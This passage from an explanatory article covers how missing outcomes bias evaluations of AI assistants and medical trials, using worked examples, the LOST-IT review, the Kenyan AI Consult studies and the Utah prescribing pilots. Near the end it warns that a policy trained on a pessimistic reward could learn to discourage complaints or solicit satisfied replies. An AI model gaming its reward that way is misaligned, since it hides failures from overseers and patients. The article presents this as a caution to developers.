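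Each range is as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing, so a larger study doesn't narrow it. For a small study, the reader also has to add the usual margin for sampling error.

Adding the shares of outcomes missing from the two arms gives a quick check on a claimed improvement, because filling in those outcomes can reduce the difference between the arms by at most that sum. If each arm is missing 2% of its outcomes, a 5-point improvement would still be at least 1 point. If each is missing 20%, the true result could easily be a decline.

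The ranges are almost useless for most user feedback. Users rated 0.6% of turns with the Google coding assistant in Nam and colleagues' study, so the range for the share of satisfied users would be 99.4 percentage points wide. The range would be even wider for Meta's live test, where hearts rose by 28% but more than 99.8% of replies still got none.

### Tipping points

A tipping-point analysis works backwards from the conclusion, by calculating what would have to be true of the missing cases for the other option to be better. If half of B's silent patients recovered, B's total is 240 + 360 = 600 recoveries. A already has 140, so it needs more than 460 of its 740 silent patients to have recovered, or 62%. In general, if s_A and s_B are the recovery rates among the silent patients, A is better when

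140 + 740 × s_A > 240 + 720 × s_B

| Share of B's silent patients who recovered | Share of A's silent patients who must have recovered for A to be better |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 14% |
| 25% | More than 38% |
| 50% | More than 62% |
| 75% | More than 86% |
| 89% or more | Impossible |

So A is better only if its patients with missing outcomes did at least 11 to 14 points better than B's. People who know the service may have evidence about that difference, which makes it easier to argue about than the worst-case ranges.

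A modest-sounding assumption about the silent patients can also lead a developer to choose the worse style. Because the two groups of patients were similar to begin with, the developer might assume that the silent patients did about equally well under both styles, to within 10 percentage points. B would then be better in every case the developer considered, even though it is actually the worse style. The assumption is wrong because the advice affected who replied, and the true rates among silent patients are 76% for A and 50% for B.

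### Arguing for a plausible range

*Potential impact on estimated treatment effects of information lost to follow-up* (Akl, Briel and colleagues, 2012) discusses kinds of evidence that can support an assumption about missing patients' outcomes. One is the reason for the loss. Patients who moved away probably did better than patients whom researchers excluded for failing to improve, so an analyst can make a different assumption for each group. Another is what the missing patients were like at the start of the study, since older and sicker patients would probably have had worse outcomes. A third is what researchers found when they traced the missing patients in a similar study.

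How to treat missing outcomes also depends on the setting. Quit-smoking trials generally count people who lose contact as still smoking. In a trial of a drug to prevent heart transplant rejection, researchers assumed that patients who lost contact had bad outcomes, which is reasonable because transplant patients normally have strong reasons to stay in touch.

In the advice example, suppose the developer finds that advice in style A ends with "contact me if this doesn't improve" and advice in style B with "let me know when you're better". The silent patients under A then probably did better than those who replied, and the silent patients under B probably did worse. With only this assumption, the range for A narrows to 54–88% and the range for B to 24–86%. The evidence no longer seems to favor B, but the ranges still overlap too much to choose A.

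When a range is too wide to act on, the best remedy is usually to trace a random sample of the patients who didn't reply. If that isn't possible, the developer still has to use one style or the other and can reasonably choose based on cost or convenience, but can't claim that the replies showed which style helps more patients.

### Recalculating published trials

Akl and colleagues' review, LOST-IT, shows how often missing patients could overturn respected medical results. It covered 235 randomized trials, published in five leading medical journals between 2005 and 2007, that had each reported a statistically significant effect on a yes-or-no outcome that matters to patients, such as death. For 31 of the trials, the report gave no information on whether any patients were lost to follow-up. Among the 191 trials that reported losses, the median loss was 6% of patients.

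The team then filled in the missing outcomes for the 160 trials whose results stayed significant in a simple analysis of the patients with known outcomes. In the worst case for the treatment, every patient lost to follow-up in the treatment arm had the bad outcome and no lost patient in the control arm did, and 58% of the trials' results were no longer significant. The researchers considered this assumption too extreme to be realistic, so they also tried milder assumptions, in which lost patients had bad outcomes at up to five times the rate of patients who stayed. They took that upper limit from Geng and colleagues' tracing of HIV patients in Africa.

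| Rate of bad outcomes among lost patients in the treatment arm, relative to those who stayed | Trials that lose significance if lost control patients did the same as those who stayed | Trials that lose significance if the multiple is the same in both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 0% |
| 2 times | 15% | 0% |
| 3 times | 26% | 0% |
| 5 times | 33% | Under 1% |

The last column is the most useful for judging AI systems. Even if lost patients did five times as badly as the patients who were followed, almost no result changed as long as this held in both arms. The danger is that lost patients fare differently in each arm, just as selective replies bias a reward model only when whether people reply depends on the response.

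A treatment may still work even if its trial lost significance, since a tiny change can make a barely significant result nonsignificant. But the team treated its filled-in outcomes as if they were real data, which makes results look more certain than they are. If the team had allowed for that uncertainty, more trials would have lost significance.

A later review, *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* (Fong, Ford and colleagues, 2020), repeated the exercise for 117 heart trials from 2014 to 2018 and found less of a problem. The median loss was only 2%. If lost patients in the treatment arm did three times as badly as those who stayed, and lost control patients did the same as those who stayed, the results of 16% of trials were no longer statistically significant, compared with 26% in LOST-IT. The reviews covered different fields, so better follow-up may be only part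 of the explanation.

LOST-IT's range of multiples, from one to five, would be a poor default for AI products because it assumes that missing people did at least as badly as those with recorded outcomes. That is often true of lost patients but may not be true of silent users. In the advice example, style A's silent patients failed about half as often as those who replied, so the correct multiple would be about 0.5, which is below LOST-IT's range.

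### Deciding what to measure before seeing the results

An analyst who chooses assumptions after seeing the results can usually find some that support the preferred conclusion. Guidance for medical trials therefore recommends that researchers make the main choices in advance.

The US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends preventing missing data over correcting for it. Any correction relies on assumptions about people nobody observed, and phoning them can make some of those assumptions unnecessary. The report devotes a chapter to sensitivity analysis, which checks how much a result changes under different assumptions. It also notes that some studies stop collecting some or all data once a participant stops the treatment. An AI company does the same if it stops tracking people who turn its assistant off, and those people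 may well be the ones the assistant served worst.

Drug regulators agree on common standards for trials through an international council called ICH. Under ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), researchers first define the estimand, a precise description of the effect they want to measure. They then choose a method to estimate it, and finally plan sensitivity analyses that test the method's assumptions while targeting the same estimand.

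The definition has to cover events that happen after treatment starts and change what the outcome means. Suppose a patient follows the health assistant's advice for two days, gets worse, sees a doctor and recovers. A company could measure recovery after using the assistant, whatever else the patient did, and count this patient as a success. It could instead estimate recovery if no doctor had been available, but then this patient's outcome is unknown. Both targets are legitimate, but if the company chooses between them after seeing the data, it can choose the one that makes the assistant look better.

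ICH distinguishes missing data from events such as stopping treatment or death. If a patient stops taking a drug but can still be reached by phone, their outcome can be recorded, and whether to use it depends on the estimand. If a patient leaves the study, their outcome is unknown and the data are missing. If a patient dies, later measurements don't exist, so there are no missing values to fill in.

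A sensitivity analysis must test the assumptions behind a result. Agreement between methods that share an assumption doesn't test it, though such agreement is a common source of false reassurance. In the advice example, weighting the replies, predicting the missing outcomes and combining the two all give the same wrong ranking, because all three assume that outcomes are missing at random. A company could report all three as sensitivity analyses and cite their agreement as support. To test the assumption, it would have to vary the recovery rate among patients who didn't reply, separately for each style. Measuring satisfaction instead of recovery wouldn't be a sensitivity analysis either, because it changes what is being estimated.

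### Two studies of an AI assistant in Kenya

Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network, has tested its AI Consult tool in two large studies that handled missing outcomes very differently. The tool checks clinicians' notes during a visit and flags possible errors.

In the first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. In the AI group, 38.5% of patients answered the follow-up call, compared with 38.6% in the other group. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

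The nearly identical response rates are a good sign, but they don't show that the same kinds of patients answered in each group. The worst-case ranges for patients not feeling better are about 1.5% to 63% with the tool and 1.7% to 63% without it. A small change in assumptions would also erase the tool's advantage. If the silent patients in the group without the tool were like those who answered, the advantage would disappear once 4.6% of the silent patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better. The researchers sensibly called this comparison exploratory.

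For their main finding, physicians graded the notes from a random sample of visits. The AI group made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Selective follow-up can't explain this result, because patients didn't have to answer a call for their visits to be graded. But the physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement could be in the writing rather than the care. When language models did the grading, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%. The researchers suggest this may be because a language model had also checked the notes as clinicians wrote them.

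The study also suggests that patients' behavior can be a misleading measure of quality. Patients who got medication the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who got only appropriate medication (7.9% against 12.3%). A tool that stopped clinicians from prescribing unnecessary drugs could therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere and look worse on this measure, even with complete follow-up.

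In the second study, a randomized trial, Agweyu and colleagues phoned patients repeatedly and lost touch with under 1% of them. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool reduces treatment failure, though a modest benefit remains possible.

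The 90 lost patients were a small share of the trial, but it had only 196 treatment failures, so it lost almost one patient for every two failures. The median in LOST-IT was about one for every four. The losses were also uneven, with 61 in the AI arm and 29 in the control arm. If treatment had failed for all 61 and for none of the 29, the failure rates would be 3.4% in the AI arm and 2.0% in the control arm, and the tool would appear harmful.

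A statistically significant harm would require an unlikely pattern of failures. In a simple comparison that ignores clinics and clinicians, about 23 of the 61 patients would have to have failed, even if none of the 29 had. That is a failure rate of 38%, about 17 times the rate among the patients whom staff reached. At five times the rate among reached patients, LOST-IT's upper limit, the 61 would add only about seven failures.

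The researchers created a bigger gap by excluding 254 patients who had seen more than one clinician from the same arm. Another 11 patients withdrew. LOST-IT counts people as lost if a trial excludes them without reporting their outcomes, so by its definition this trial lost 355 patients, more than its total number of failures. The worst-case range for the tool's effect then runs from 3.2 points fewer failures to 4.1 points more. Patients who see several clinicians may be sicker than average. Staff may well have phoned many of the excluded patients anyway. If so, publishing their outcomes would narrow the range with little extra work.

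The adjustment for clinics also matters more than any plausible assumption about the 90 lost patients. Failure was slightly more common with the tool before the adjustment and less common after it, so a reader needs to see both figures. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one arm than the other. One had 1,088 in the AI arm and 401 in the control arm, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics with mostly AI patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is.

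As in the first study, experts gave higher ratings to the notes of clinicians who had the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research center involved in the trial, announced this finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The announcement's opening sentence adds that the tool didn't significantly change short-term patient outcomes, but someone who read only the headline could easily think that patients had done better.

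### Checking prescriptions in Utah

The gap between good decisions and good outcomes also matters for AI systems that prescribe drugs. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three new pilot programs in Utah, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The programs could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

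Nolla Health's acne pilot has three stages of oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

All three stages check the AI's decisions. A physician can judge whether a cream suits the patient's description of their skin, but not whether the acne later cleared or the cream caused a rash. If physicians rarely object, that shows the AI prescribes much as they would. To claim that patients did well, the company would need to contact them later and report how many it reached.

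It would be hard to tell why a patient stopped using the service. Prices start at $4.99 a month, and someone may stop paying because their skin has cleared or because the treatment didn't work. If the company draws the sample for the weekly check at random, staff could call the same patients about three months later to find out. With 200 answers and a 60% success rate, the standard error of that rate would be about 3.5 percentage points.

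### Training on the worst plausible outcome

A developer can also build this kind of caution into training, by giving each missing outcome the lowest value that seems plausible. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm does this in an extreme form when it treats rewards it has never seen as the worst possible. More generally, let l be the lowest plausible success rate among silent cases. An action's pessimistic score is then

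share with a recorded success + share with no record × l

If l is 0 for both styles, the scores in the advice example are 14% for A and 24% for B, the same as when silence counts as failure. Training then favors the worse style, because a pessimistic assumption can't make up for the lack of information about the silent patients.

Pessimistic scoring works better when the developer has some data on silent patients. Suppose the developer traces 100 silent patients for each style and finds recovery rates of 76% for A and 50% for B. Allowing for chance, the lowest plausible rates among silent patients are about 67% for A and 40% for B. The overall pessimistic scores are then 64% for A and 53% for B, so training favors A.

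A stricter form of pessimism is to change the policy only if the new one would be better under every plausible assumption. With the replies alone, a developer using A would not switch to B, because B could be 64 points worse, and a developer using B would not switch to A, because A could be 82 points worse. This rule makes sense if a mistake could kill someone, but it keeps the current policy in place even if that policy is bad.

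Pessimism also puts new treatments at a disadvantage. Suppose an established treatment has recorded outcomes for 90% of its patients, and 60% of those outcomes are good. A new treatment has recorded outcomes for only 30%, and 80% of those are good. If the lowest plausible success rate among missing patients is 30% for both, the established treatment scores 57% and the new one 45%. The new treatment may be much better, but it will rank lower until someone follows up more of its patients.

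Another problem arises if the policy can influence who replies. A recorded failure scores 0, while a silent one scores l. With l at 40%, a policy scores 0.4 for every failure it prevents from being recorded, so training could teach it to discourage complaints. Setting l to 0 removes this incentive, but the policy can still raise its score by getting more of the satisfied people to reply. Even when training uses a pessimistic l, the developer should keep using traced cases to check reply rates among recovered and unrecovered patients.

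### What to disclose

Few medical trials have reported enough for readers to judge the missing cases. Of the 204 trials in LOST-IT that reported whether any patients were lost to follow-up, 9 compared the lost patients with those who stayed, and 15 discussed what the losses might mean for the result. In Fong and colleagues' more recent review, none of the 91 trials that lost patients made this comparison.

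A company that claims its AI system improved real outcomes should publish at least the following:

- the number of cases assigned to each version of the system, counted before any exclusions
- the number of recorded outcomes in each group, and the number missing for each reason, including cases its own software discarded
- how the missing cases differed from the recorded ones at the start
- the exact outcome and follow-up window, and whether the company chose them before seeing the results
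- the worst-case range, and the tipping point at which the conclusion would change
- how many missing cases the company tried to trace, how many it found, and what had happened to them
- whether it also used the outcome as a reward in training, since a policy may have learned to change what gets recorded

Most of this can be reported in a few lines. In the advice example, the developer could report that 260 of 1,000 patients replied under style A and 280 of 1,000 under style B, and that 54% of A's repliers had recovered, compared with 86% of B's. They could add that A would be better overall if the recovery rate among patients who didn't reply was at least 14 points higher under A than under B, and that tracing 100 of these patients per style found it was 26 points higher. Readers could then see why the developer chose A even though B's repliers recovered more often.
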